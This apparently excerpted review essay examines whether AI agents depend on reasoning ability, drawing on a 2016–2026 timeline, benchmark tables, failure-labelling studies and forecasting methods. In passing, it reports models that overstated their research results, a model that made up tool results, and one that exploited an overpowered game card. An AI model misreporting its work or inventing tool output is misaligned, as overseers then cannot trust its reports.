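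Small models are a poor guide to how large an effect will be in large models, or even to its direction. In Yang and colleagues' text games, the large reasoning model completed nearly twice as many tasks as its chatbot counterpart. But a small Qwen model distilled from R1, meaning it was trained on R1's written reasoning, completed a tenth as many as the ordinary version while writing 24 times as much. A small Llama model distilled from R1 also did worse, falling from 8% to 1%. The training method may also explain part of the difference, because R1 learned to reason largely by reinforcement learning, while distilled models imitate another model's reasoning. Imitation also did the most harm to reasoning in the experiments that trained models to act.

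Some effects probably shrink as models grow. A large model succeeds at more tasks from the start, so it has more successes to learn from and is less likely to get stuck below the capability floor. It may also have more room to learn a new skill without overwriting an old one. But size alone doesn't teach a model to use tools properly, since R1 is large and still made up tool results.

The experiments give the least support to the simplest views. Reasoning is not sufficient for agency in any of these models, and strong reasoning is not a prerequisite for agency in a narrow, well-practiced job. For varied work, the experiments favor a mixture of two views: that using tools, recovering from errors and knowing when to act are partly separate skills that need their own training, and that reasoning makes some of that training more efficient or its results less fragile. None of the experiments tests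 whether several days of varied work requires strong reasoning. Testing that would take a large model with extensive agent training but poor reasoning.

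## The order in which abilities arrived, 2016 to 2026

If agents depend on reasoning, good reasoners should have come before good agents. OpenAI's levels also imply that useful agents should have come before AI that helps with invention. The last ten years match this order only roughly. Attempts to build agents before there were good language models mostly failed. But Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI later built strong agents on models that weren't reasoning models. And by late 2026, AI was proving famous conjectures while agents still failed to finish most long office tasks.

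| Date | System | What was new | Built on a reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | OpenAI's Universe | Agents learn games and simple browser tasks from the screen | No, nor on a language model |
| December 2021 | OpenAI's WebGPT | Searches the web to answer questions | No |
| Spring 2023 | AutoGPT | Runs GPT-4 in a loop on open-ended projects | No |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | Thinks at length before answering | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
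| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | Operates a computer with mouse and keyboard | No |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Uses websites for its user | Partly |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's Deep Research | Writes reports from many web pages | Yes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Code | Thinks at length or not, as the user chooses | Yes |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex agent | Works on software tasks by itself | Yes |
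| July 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 | Open model trained for agentic work | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Leads in both computer use and research mathematics | Yes |

### Agents without language

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes software that let an AI system use a computer as a person does, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The software came with about a thousand Flash games and 80 small browser tasks, which ranged from clicking a button to answering a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience of some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly.

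The agents were good at tasks that needed fast reactions. One learned within an hour to play a sped-up version of Pong and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. But reinforcement learning failed on some browser tasks because the agents started with no knowledge and acted at random until something earned a reward. If a form requires five clicks in the right order and the page has 20 things to click, a random agent will succeed on average once in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, it would need about a year to earn one reward.

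Andrej Karpathy, who worked on these browser tasks, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the project was "way too early". Rewards were too rare to learn from, and the networks had no useful representation of what was on the screen. Karpathy said "you have to get the language model first", and developers now train such agents on top of a large language model, which has learned those representations from text.

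What the agents of that time learned didn't carry over to new tasks, as Yao found with text adventures. Scientific American (2016) reported that a network could learn to navigate one 3D maze and still be unable to navigate another. The researcher José Hernández-Orallo said that even changing the maze's color left such a system "completely lost".

Universe is good evidence that capable agents first need language and general knowledge, since it lacked those rather than advanced reasoning. It supports putting chatbots below agents on OpenAI's scale but provides no evidence about reasoners. Even a language model wasn't always necessary, because OpenAI got some of the failed browser tasks to work by training agents to copy recorded human demonstrations. Zvi similarly argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that abilities tend to arrive quickly once the groundwork exists, and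 that focused effort before then can still make a lot of progress but may eventually stall.

Demonstrations worked much better once developers could use them to train language models. In December 2021, almost three years before o1, OpenAI presented WebGPT, a narrow agent based on GPT-3. It could search the web, follow links and collect quotations through a text-only browser. OpenAI trained it on people's searches and on their ratings of its answers, and evaluators preferred its best answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

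AutoGPT failed in 2023 with a stronger model than WebGPT's, but it attempted far more varied work. Its model, GPT-4, was a weak reasoner by later standards. Epoch AI measured it at 31% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25%. GPT-4 also had no known training in running a long project by itself, whereas WebGPT was trained for its much smaller job. Either the weak reasoning or the lack of training could explain the failure.

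### Agents without a reasoning model

In October 2024, less than six weeks after OpenAI unveiled o1-preview, Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first leading model that could operate an ordinary computer. Anthropic did not have a reasoning model until the following February, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Willison, 2025).

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, while the next-best system scored 7.8%. With more steps allowed, Sonnet scored 22.0%. It also scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, which was higher than o1-preview's score.

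According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company built on its earlier work on images and tool use, and taught Claude to count pixels so that it could tell how far to move the cursor. Claude practiced on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. It generalized from these faster than the researchers expected, and retried tasks when it ran into obstacles. The researchers regard computer use mainly as a way for AI systems to apply cognitive skills they already have. That is close to Altman's argument about reasoners and agents, except that Claude wasn't a reasoning model.

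Comparing the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the June version is more informative than comparing release dates. The GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath scores come from Epoch AI, and the rest come from Anthropic.

| Test | June 2024 version | October 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 54% | 55% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1% | 2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 33.4% | 49.0% |
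| tau-bench, retail | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| tau-bench, airline | 36.0% | 46.0% |

Claude became a much better agent in four months, gaining nearly 16 points in software repair, while its scores on two hard reasoning tests, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, barely changed. FrontierMath was too difficult to measure much difference between the two versions, and GitLab, an early customer, found the new version's reasoning up to 10% stronger. Still, it's hard to attribute the gain in software repair to better reasoning when the GPQA Diamond score hardly moved.

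Kimi K2 followed in July 2025. Moonshot AI calls it "a reflex-grade model without long thinking" and says it was optimized for agentic tasks (*Kimi K2*). The technical report, also titled *Kimi K2* (2025), describes generating agent training data on a large scale, then using reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Cuadron and colleagues had measured o1 at 29% on the same benchmark, but with a different harness.

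Estimates of K2's reasoning ability differ. Epoch AI measured it at 55% on GPQA Diamond and 2% on FrontierMath, well below o1's 76% and 9%. By those figures, K2 was a better agent than o1 despite being worse at reasoning. But Moonshot reports 75.1% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as o1. If Moonshot's figure is right, K2 differed from a reasoning model mainly in how much it wrote before answering.

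Claude 3.5 Sonnet and K2 show that a developer can build a strong agent without first having a reasoning model. A strong agent may still need good reasoning, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for one, wasn't a bad reasoner. It did better on GPQA Diamond than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chatbot at the time, which scored 49%.

Altman could also reply that neither model was a level-three agent, which would have to work for several days. In October 2024, Claude finished fewer than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld, which typically take a person about two minutes each.

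### Agents built on reasoning models

OpenAI took the route Altman had described. In January 2025 it launched Operator, whose model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning. Deep Research followed in February and the Codex agent in May, both running on versions of the reasoning model o3. They came four to eight months after o1-preview, so "relatively quickly" was a fair prediction. But a good reasoner was only the starting point, because OpenAI trained the models behind these products specifically for browsing or software engineering.

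Anthropic instead added reasoning to a model that was already a good agent. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) describes a single model that can answer at once or think at length first. The company trained it somewhat less on competition problems in mathematics and computer science, and more on the kinds of work its business customers do. Its main result in software repair came from runs without extended thinking, but even in those runs the model had a "planning tool" in which it could write down its thoughts as it worked.

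Moonshot AI went in the same direction as Anthropic. It had a thinking version of K2 by November 2025, when METR added that version to its measurements. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* offers one model in four modes: instant answers, thinking, a single agent, and a "swarm" that splits a job among up to 100 agents.

By 2026 the two lines of development had merged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports state-of-the-art results in computer use and software engineering for a model that also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Once developers train every leading model in both reasoning and acting, release dates no longer show which ability came first.

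### Computer use lagged behind

Even in 2025, agents were much better at some kinds of work than at others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and the time people need for each task. Many had only one overall score per model. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as in its own software tests, and calculated the horizon that would produce the model's score.

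| Kind of work | Time horizon, early 2025 | How fast it was growing |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming, METR's own software tasks | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | At a similar rate |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

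A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people completed about 73% of OSWorld's computer-use tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time completed just over 40%.

Only computer-use agents lagged behind reasoning. METR's software tasks also require a model to act over many steps, and models' time horizons on them were about as long as on exam questions. Dependence on reasoning wouldn't explain the gap between the two kinds of agent, since both used the same models. OSWorld traces 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubts that this is the full explanation, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

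METR warned that its estimate for OSWorld was very uncertain, and it still cites the 2025 comparison on its main page on time horizons. Newer benchmark scores allow a rough update. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version of OSWorld, above the human score on the original. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) replaced it with 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim through an old company portal, find the right amount among messy receipts, check it against email and bank records, and adjust when a new message changes the job partway through. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

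METR's assumption implies that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Claude's odds of failure were about 3.9 to 1, so its tasks would have to be about a fifth as long for it to have an even chance of success. That puts its horizon in computer use at around 20 minutes. The old OSWorld gives a similar estimate of about 13 minutes. By then, METR's software measurements had reached about 16 hours, where its tests stop being reliable, so the gap was still close to fifty-fold.

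Scores rose quickly in the following months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, with credit for partly finished tasks. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% for tasks fully completed. Anthropic modified the tasks and grading for that run, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Taken at face value, 41.7% implies a horizon of about an hour, compared with about a working week for software.

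These calculations treat every task as if it had the median length, and OSWorld 2.0 deliberately includes features that earlier tests had neglected. But the calculations fit METR's finding that computer use is improving about as fast as software work but remains behind. Agents could do the several days of software work that level three requires, at least when tests could check the result, while their typical limit in office work was still around an hour.

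### Invention before agency was complete

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which optimization problems are too hard to solve even approximately. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. OpenAI's scale defines level four as aiding in invention, and these results clearly meet that standard, so level four began before level three was complete.

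AI did much worse at research without a precise target. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the problem.

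Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that other researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results.

Someone trying to prove a famous conjecture knows exactly what to prove, and other mathematicians or a proof-checking program can verify the answer. The task is more like an extremely hard exam question than several days of work for a client. Someone inventing a training method has to decide which experiments are worth running, whether a small gain is real, and when to give up on an idea. Those decisions depend heavily on agentic skills, although they also take reasoning.

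Level four seems to contain at least two kinds of work, which a single ladder of levels can't represent. AI could reach one mainly by getting better at reasoning, while the other still required better agents. The contrast isn't perfect, since a system searching for a long proof may also write programs, keep notes and abandon failed approaches.

### Other reasons for the usual order

Apart from these exceptions, products reached the public in roughly the order on OpenAI's scale. Chatbots came first, then o1, and then the agents that became popular in 2025. But even many cases in this order can't prove that agents depend on reasoning, because other causes would produce the same order.

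One possible explanation for this order is that reasoning may have come first simply because it was cheaper to train. The web is full of text, and mathematics problems with known answers are easy to find, but records of office work are hard to find. OSWorld 2.0 reports that companies rarely share their real procedures, which often involve sensitive data, and that public material consists mostly of introductory tutorials. The project had to build 31 working imitations of services such as email and banking. A company that wants to train agents on such work faces similar costs, whereas a program can grade a mathematics answer almost for free.

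Investment and demand also affected the order. Anthropic chose to focus less on competition problems and more on business tasks, and it had a computer-using agent before it had a reasoning model. OpenAI made the opposite choice. If Anthropic had been the larger company in 2024, people might now think of agents as the stage before reasoners.

Release dates also depend on when a company is willing to release something. Anthropic launched computer use while it was still slow and error-prone, partly because it preferred to deal with the safety problems before its models became more dangerous. A more cautious company with the same model might have waited a year. The six-week gap between o1-preview and Claude's computer use is therefore almost no evidence of which ability researchers achieved first.

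The speed of progress might be better evidence than the order. If reasoning makes agents easier to build, agents should have improved faster once reasoning models existed. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. That speedup fits the prediction, but o1-preview came out only in September 2024, so some of it probably came earlier. On METR's newer and longer tasks, the doubling time in November 2026 was about 3.6 months, only slightly shorter than the 2024 estimate, although nearly every leading agent then used a reasoning model.

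## Studies of where agents go wrong

If weak reasoning is what holds agents back, most of their failures should be failures of reasoning. Researchers have begun to check this by reading records of failed runs and labeling the cause of each failure. Many of the failures they find don't look like weak reasoning, such as forgetting a fact or asking too few questions. But a failure often fits several labels, and even a perfect count would show only what limits today's agents.

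### How researchers label failures

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran agents on websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. The agents used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and 1,995 of their 3,132 trajectories failed. The researchers sorted the failures into seven categories drawn from earlier papers and from a method engineers use to anticipate how a product might fail.

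| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | Something changes or an action fails, and the agent doesn't notice or can't cope |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent misses part of it |
| False assumption | The agent acts on a guess it never checked |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps, order or command |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores a fact that is still in its context |
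| Memory limitation | The agent loses a fact that no longer fits in its context |
| History error accumulation | The agent keeps building on an early mistake |

Two experts labeled the same 40 failed trajectories. The usual measure of their agreement is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Theirs was 0.61. If chance alone would make them agree 30% of the time, they agreed on about 73% of the trajectories and named different causes for about 11 of the 40.

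A language model then labeled the full set. On 40 trajectories checked, its kappa with one human labeler was 0.84, which was closer agreement than two people had with each other. That doesn't make the model more accurate. The researchers had calibrated it first, so it may have picked up one expert's way of drawing the boundaries between labels.

### What happens as tasks get longer

Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks by adding steps or by joining several tasks. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks and 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three lengths. If each length had added one more task as hard as the first, and errors had been independent, it would have succeeded 74% of the time at the fourth length. Combining tasks seems to have added difficulties that the separate tasks didn't have.

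The paper concludes that planning and memory failures increasingly dominate as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but the published breakdowns are by domain and model, not by task length, so they can't confirm it.

| Domain | Success rate | Planning errors, as a share of failures | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | 74.9% | Environment (11.3%) |
| Operating systems | 40.3% | 36.7% | Instruction (25.9%) |
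| Databases | 36.9% | 79.3% | False assumption (7.5%) |
| Robot arms | 42.2% | 94.9% | – |

Planning errors are the largest category in every study. Whether most of these agents' failures were failures of reasoning, or only a few, therefore depends on whether planning is a kind of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues list planning and reasoning as separate faculties, but working out which steps a goal requires is an inference that could easily appear on an exam. The category also includes malformed commands, which have little to do with either planning or reasoning.

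The harness explains some of the differences between domains. The agent with the robot arms had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried it out. It couldn't lose track or miss a change partway through, so nearly every failure had to be a planning error.

For websites and operating systems, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini always completed in their short form. This is a sensible way to study length, but it excludes tasks the model couldn't have reasoned through at any length, so the study probably undercounts failures of hard reasoning.

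The models also failed in different ways. On operating systems, memory limitations caused 25% of GPT-5-mini's failures, while Claude's were mostly environment (44%) and instruction (23%) failures. So even agents from the same year may have different main weaknesses.

### One failure with several labels

One example in the paper shows how much depends on the labeler. An agent on a shopping website apparently has two tasks, opening the Video Games category and reporting the total of the latest canceled order. Wang and colleagues built their examples from known failure patterns, so this one may be more clear-cut than a real run.

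1. At step 4, the agent is on the orders page but leaves for Video Games without reading the orders.
2. At step 10, it is back on the orders page and does the same thing again.
3. On another visit, it reads that the order came to $365.42, then goes to Video Games without reporting it. Once there, it decides to open the account page to find the latest canceled order. (This part comes from a separate example that seems to show the same run.)
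4. At step 32, it reads the total again, plans to report it after visiting Video Games, and leaves.
5. The harness ends the run at its limit of 60 steps. The agent has never given the answer.

The agent searches for a number it has just read, which looks like a memory failure. The paper attributes that part of the run to lost working memory. But whether this was forgetting or a memory limitation depends on whether the harness had kept the number in the model's context, which the agent's behavior alone can't show.

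It could equally be a reasoning failure. The agent concluded that it had to visit Video Games before reporting the total, though it could have done the errands in either order. It also failed to infer from its earlier visits that one errand was already done.

Or the agent may have had poor control over its own actions. By step 32 it had the right answer and intended to report it, so it only had to act and stop. (On Guo and colleagues' banking tasks, exam scores predicted stopping less well than any other skill.) The paper labels the longer version of the run "history error accumulation."

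A better way to find the cause is to change one thing and run the agent again. If it succeeds when the harness keeps showing it the total, memory was at least part of the problem. If the model is given the same history as an exam question and correctly answers that the agent should now report $365.42, it can do the necessary reasoning, and the problem is in how it acts.

Changing the harness can greatly change how well an agent performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals for itself. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. Someone reading the failed runs might well have blamed the model's reasoning rather than the harness, since the games are meant to test reasoning.

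### Needing a tool and not calling it

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked inside the network for failures of control. They gave four small models arithmetic problems with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool. Each model first answered every question ten times without tools. If it was wrong even once, the researchers counted the tool as necessary for that model. They then checked whether the model called the tool when it was available.

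The models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did, on 27% to 54% of the arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B's mistakes were mostly needless calculator calls, while the two Llama models skipped the calculator about three-quarters of the times they needed it. But a model counted as needing a tool if it made even one error in ten attempts without it. A model that gets a problem right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of doing that, so some of the skipped calls were reasonable.

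The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether the tool was necessary. In most of the mismatches they traced, the probe's prediction was correct and the model did the opposite. When they used the probe's predictions to force or block tool calls, mismatches on arithmetic fell from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B and from 38% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B.

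Cheng, Fan and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", but "knowing" may be too strong. They trained the probe on the correct labels, and for arithmetic it could have learned only that longer problems are harder. On factual questions, where the wording gives little clue to the difficulty, the probe was less accurate and helped less. Even so, the network contained useful information that didn't affect its decision, and better reasoning on exams wouldn't necessarily fix that.

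### Good diagnosis with too few facts

*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) separated reasoning from gathering information in medical diagnosis. Ten models diagnosed 1,000 cases under two conditions. In one, the model received all the facts. In the other, it had up to 16 turns to question a simulated patient or order tests, and had to decide when it knew enough. The table averages the results over the five sources of cases.

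| Model | Correct with all facts | Correct when it had to ask | Relevant facts it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.8% | 46.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 26.5% | 53.0% |
| Meditron3-8B | 37.9% | 12.9% | 29.7% |

GPT-5 made the most correct diagnoses in both conditions, so good reasoning clearly helped. But it found fewer of the relevant facts than Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker reasoner. GPT-5 lost 24 points when it had to ask for facts, so it evidently missed some that mattered, even though a good diagnostician may need fewer of them.

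Meditron3-8B is Llama-3.1-8B further trained on clinical data. It was slightly better than the original when given all the facts, but only half as good when it had to ask for them. Training that improves a model's answers can therefore make it a worse agent.

The researchers then divided the work between two models. Qwen2.5-7B questioned the patient, while GPT-5-mini made the diagnosis, checked whether the evidence supported it, and sent back a list of what was missing. Together they got 58.2% right, compared with 51.5% when GPT-5-mini did both jobs and 27.1% when the models swapped roles.

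Long and colleagues conclude that reasoning and gathering evidence are "partially decoupled", but their experiment also shows a connection. Qwen2.5-7B found 46% of the relevant facts when it checked its own work and 64% when GPT-5-mini checked it. Better reasoning about the diagnosis helped the model choose what to ask, as we would expect if reasoning enables agentic capability.

### Learning from practice

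Agents could overcome many of these weaknesses if they learned from their mistakes. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether they do. An agent repeatedly plays the opening of Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that models probably haven't memorized it. The agent can take notes, and only its last few playthroughs count toward its score out of 21.

In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. Part of the problem was tactical. Players lose cards to "fatigue", and the day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, which could be due to poor reasoning about the position. But the agents also kept choosing the same few types of deck when they were supposed to be exploring,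 and an outside audit found that they left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 points, so bad notes weren't the whole problem, though a later, more detailed guide helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that leading models since GPT-6 Astra have scored higher on average than the median human player. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 points higher in one setting when it had ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models gained 2 to 3 points. Luck with one strategy can exaggerate such progress. Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. But the gains from practice suggest that a weakness common to the leading models in July had partly disappeared by October.

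### Planning and deliberating

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents usually behave, whether or not they fail. It used a language model to label what the agent did at every step of 27,803 trajectories from 80 models. After adjusting for the task and the harness, it found that models differed consistently in two ways. "Planful" models state what they will do next at almost every step, and "deliberate" models analyze what they have just seen before they act.

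Models that planned more succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.38), while deliberation was almost unrelated to success (0.06). Newer models planned more and deliberated slightly less.

Planning may contribute less to success than this suggests, because newer models are better at most things. If release date and success had a correlation of 0.6, for example, the correlation between planning and success among models of the same age would be only about 0.18. The labels also cover only what an agent writes. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were among the models that showed the least planning, but OpenAI hides their raw thoughts, so they may have planned there. The near-zero result for deliberation is therefore evidence only about visible analysis, not reasoning capability.

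### Bottlenecks and prerequisites

Counting an agent's failures helps to find its bottleneck, the ability that would raise its success most if it improved now. But the count can be badly misleading about prerequisites, the abilities the agent can't do without.

A researcher who labels the cause of every failure correctly might still wrongly conclude that reasoning hardly matters. Suppose a task requires both good reasoning and good acting, as in the conjunctive model. An agent reasons well enough on 95% of attempts and acts well enough on 50%, independently, so it succeeds 47.5% of the time. Bad acting contributes to about 95% of its failures and bad reasoning to only about 10%. Yet if the agent reasoned well enough on only 5% of attempts, it would almost always fail, even with perfect acting.

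Most of the agents in these studies already reason well. GPT-5-mini, for example, reasons far better than the GPT-4 that ran AutoGPT in 2023, and Wang and colleagues gave it tasks whose short versions it could already do. Failures by such agents can't show whether the first useful agent needed to reason that well. To find out, researchers would have to study agents that have had plenty of practice in acting but reason poorly. They might find failures like those METR noted in DeepSeek-V3, whose arithmetic mistakes led it to misread its own results.

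If most failures did come from bad reasoning, that wouldn't settle the matter either, because developers might still get around it with better tests, easier steps or a tool that does the hard part. Poor reasoning would then be holding agents back, but they could improve without reasoning better.

Failure studies are more useful for judging Altman's expectation that agents would follow reasoners "relatively quickly". They show that models that reasoned well still had to learn to ask for missing facts, keep track of what they found and stop at the right time. Developers may be able to fix some of these problems quickly, as the new harness for ARC-AGI-3 suggests. Once they have fixed them, they will give agents harder tasks, and reasoning errors may again become the most common cause of failure.

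## What forecasts of AI autonomy assume about dependence

Forecasters who want to know when AI systems will do long jobs without supervision usually extrapolate something easy to measure, such as a benchmark score. The date they get depends on what they assume about how reasoning and agentic skill combine, even if they never state that assumption.

Suppose reasoning improves by 2 units a year and acting skill by 1, and both start at zero. If a job requires 4 units of each, as in the conjunctive model, agents can do it after four years, when acting skill reaches 4. If it requires 8 units in total, as in the compensatory model, they can do it after about 2.7 years. Altman's remark suggests a third case, in which the job requires 4 units of each but acting skill improves twice as fast once reasoning reaches 4. The table gives the number of years until agents can do the job.

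| Yearly progress | 4 of each | 4 of each, and reasoning speeds up acting | 8 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 2, acting 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning 4, acting 1 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning 2, acting 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Doubling the rate of progress in reasoning could therefore bring the date forward by a year, by six months, or not at all.

### A ladder and a single index

Someone who reads OpenAI's levels as a timetable expects agents soon after reasoners. That expectation matches the middle column with a large speedup, but the levels give no way to work out how large. In 2024 "relatively quickly" could have meant six months or three years.

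The Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to use for forecasting dates, but anyone who extrapolates it to predict autonomy assumes that agentic capability will keep rising along with other capabilities. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. A separate Epoch AI analysis finds gains of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

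When the index launched, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, the horizon would double every 4.3 months if the index rose 14 points a year, and every 10 months if it rose 6. The 4.3-month figure is close to what METR has measured recently. Claude Opus 4.6 also fits the ratio fairly well, since it scored 5 points above Claude Opus 4.5 and its horizon was about two and a half times as long.

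Reasoning training probably wasn't the only reason agents began improving more than twice as fast in April 2024. That was five months before o1-preview came out, and models without reasoning training also began improving faster. By Epoch AI's scores, the best of them gained only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then 10 points by February 2025. The early scores are uncertain, though, and GPT-4's could be off by four or five points.

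Agentic capability may also have started improving faster later than the index did, and its acceleration may have been smaller. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth accelerated by 90% on the index in April 2024 and by 40% on METR's time horizon in October 2024. If a 5-point gain on the index always matched one doubling of the time horizon, both would have accelerated at the same time and by the same proportion.

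Part of the speedup may come from the tests. One critic points out that most benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models, and that these newer benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's tests have a similar shift, from very short software actions to longer tasks, so the same distortion could have affected both trends. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures sped up, and the exception was WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such shift. The critic admits that this is far from conclusive.

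### Forecasting in two steps

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted general ability first and agents' scores second. Their measure of general ability was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the one they prefer. They fitted

rating = *c* × release date + *d*

agent score = σ(*e* × rating + *f*)

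where σ is the logistic function. This assumes that whatever makes people prefer a chatbot's answers rises in step with whatever makes a good agent.

The researchers checked the method on 38 older models. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the release date. But this check used ordinary tests such as GPQA, in which models only answer questions, so it couldn't show whether the method works for agents.

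In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026, one for agents in a simple harness and one for the best public harnesses.

| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 matches an expert) | 0.73 | – |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 81%, compared with a forecast of 87%. Six points is a respectable error for a forecast made a year ahead, though it means that the best agent failed 19% of the problems instead of 13%.

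More surprisingly, the forecast was too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models. If better reasoning quickly made better software agents, the real score should have beaten the forecast. Other forecasters also predicted scores that were too high on this benchmark, with a median answer of 88% by the end of the year in one survey. Progress may simply have slowed because the last problems on a benchmark tend to be the hardest.

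Even a perfect forecast wouldn't have shown that general ability drives agents' performance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

agent score = σ(*ec* × release date + *ed* + *f*)

which is a curve in the release date alone. The rating helps to estimate how steep the curve is, because many models have ratings, but then it drops out. Two unrelated abilities that both improved steadily would give an equally good forecast.

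*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a general index in the same way to predict the time horizon of Mythos, Anthropic's next model. The index accounted for almost 98% of the variation in horizons among 14 models from the reasoning era, and the predicted horizon for Mythos was about 16 hours. METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart a month later, but its tests stop being reliable at about 16 hours, so they couldn't show whether the forecast was right or too low.

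### Extrapolating the time horizon

Many forecasters skip the general index and extrapolate METR's time horizon itself. It has risen quickly in a little over a year.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
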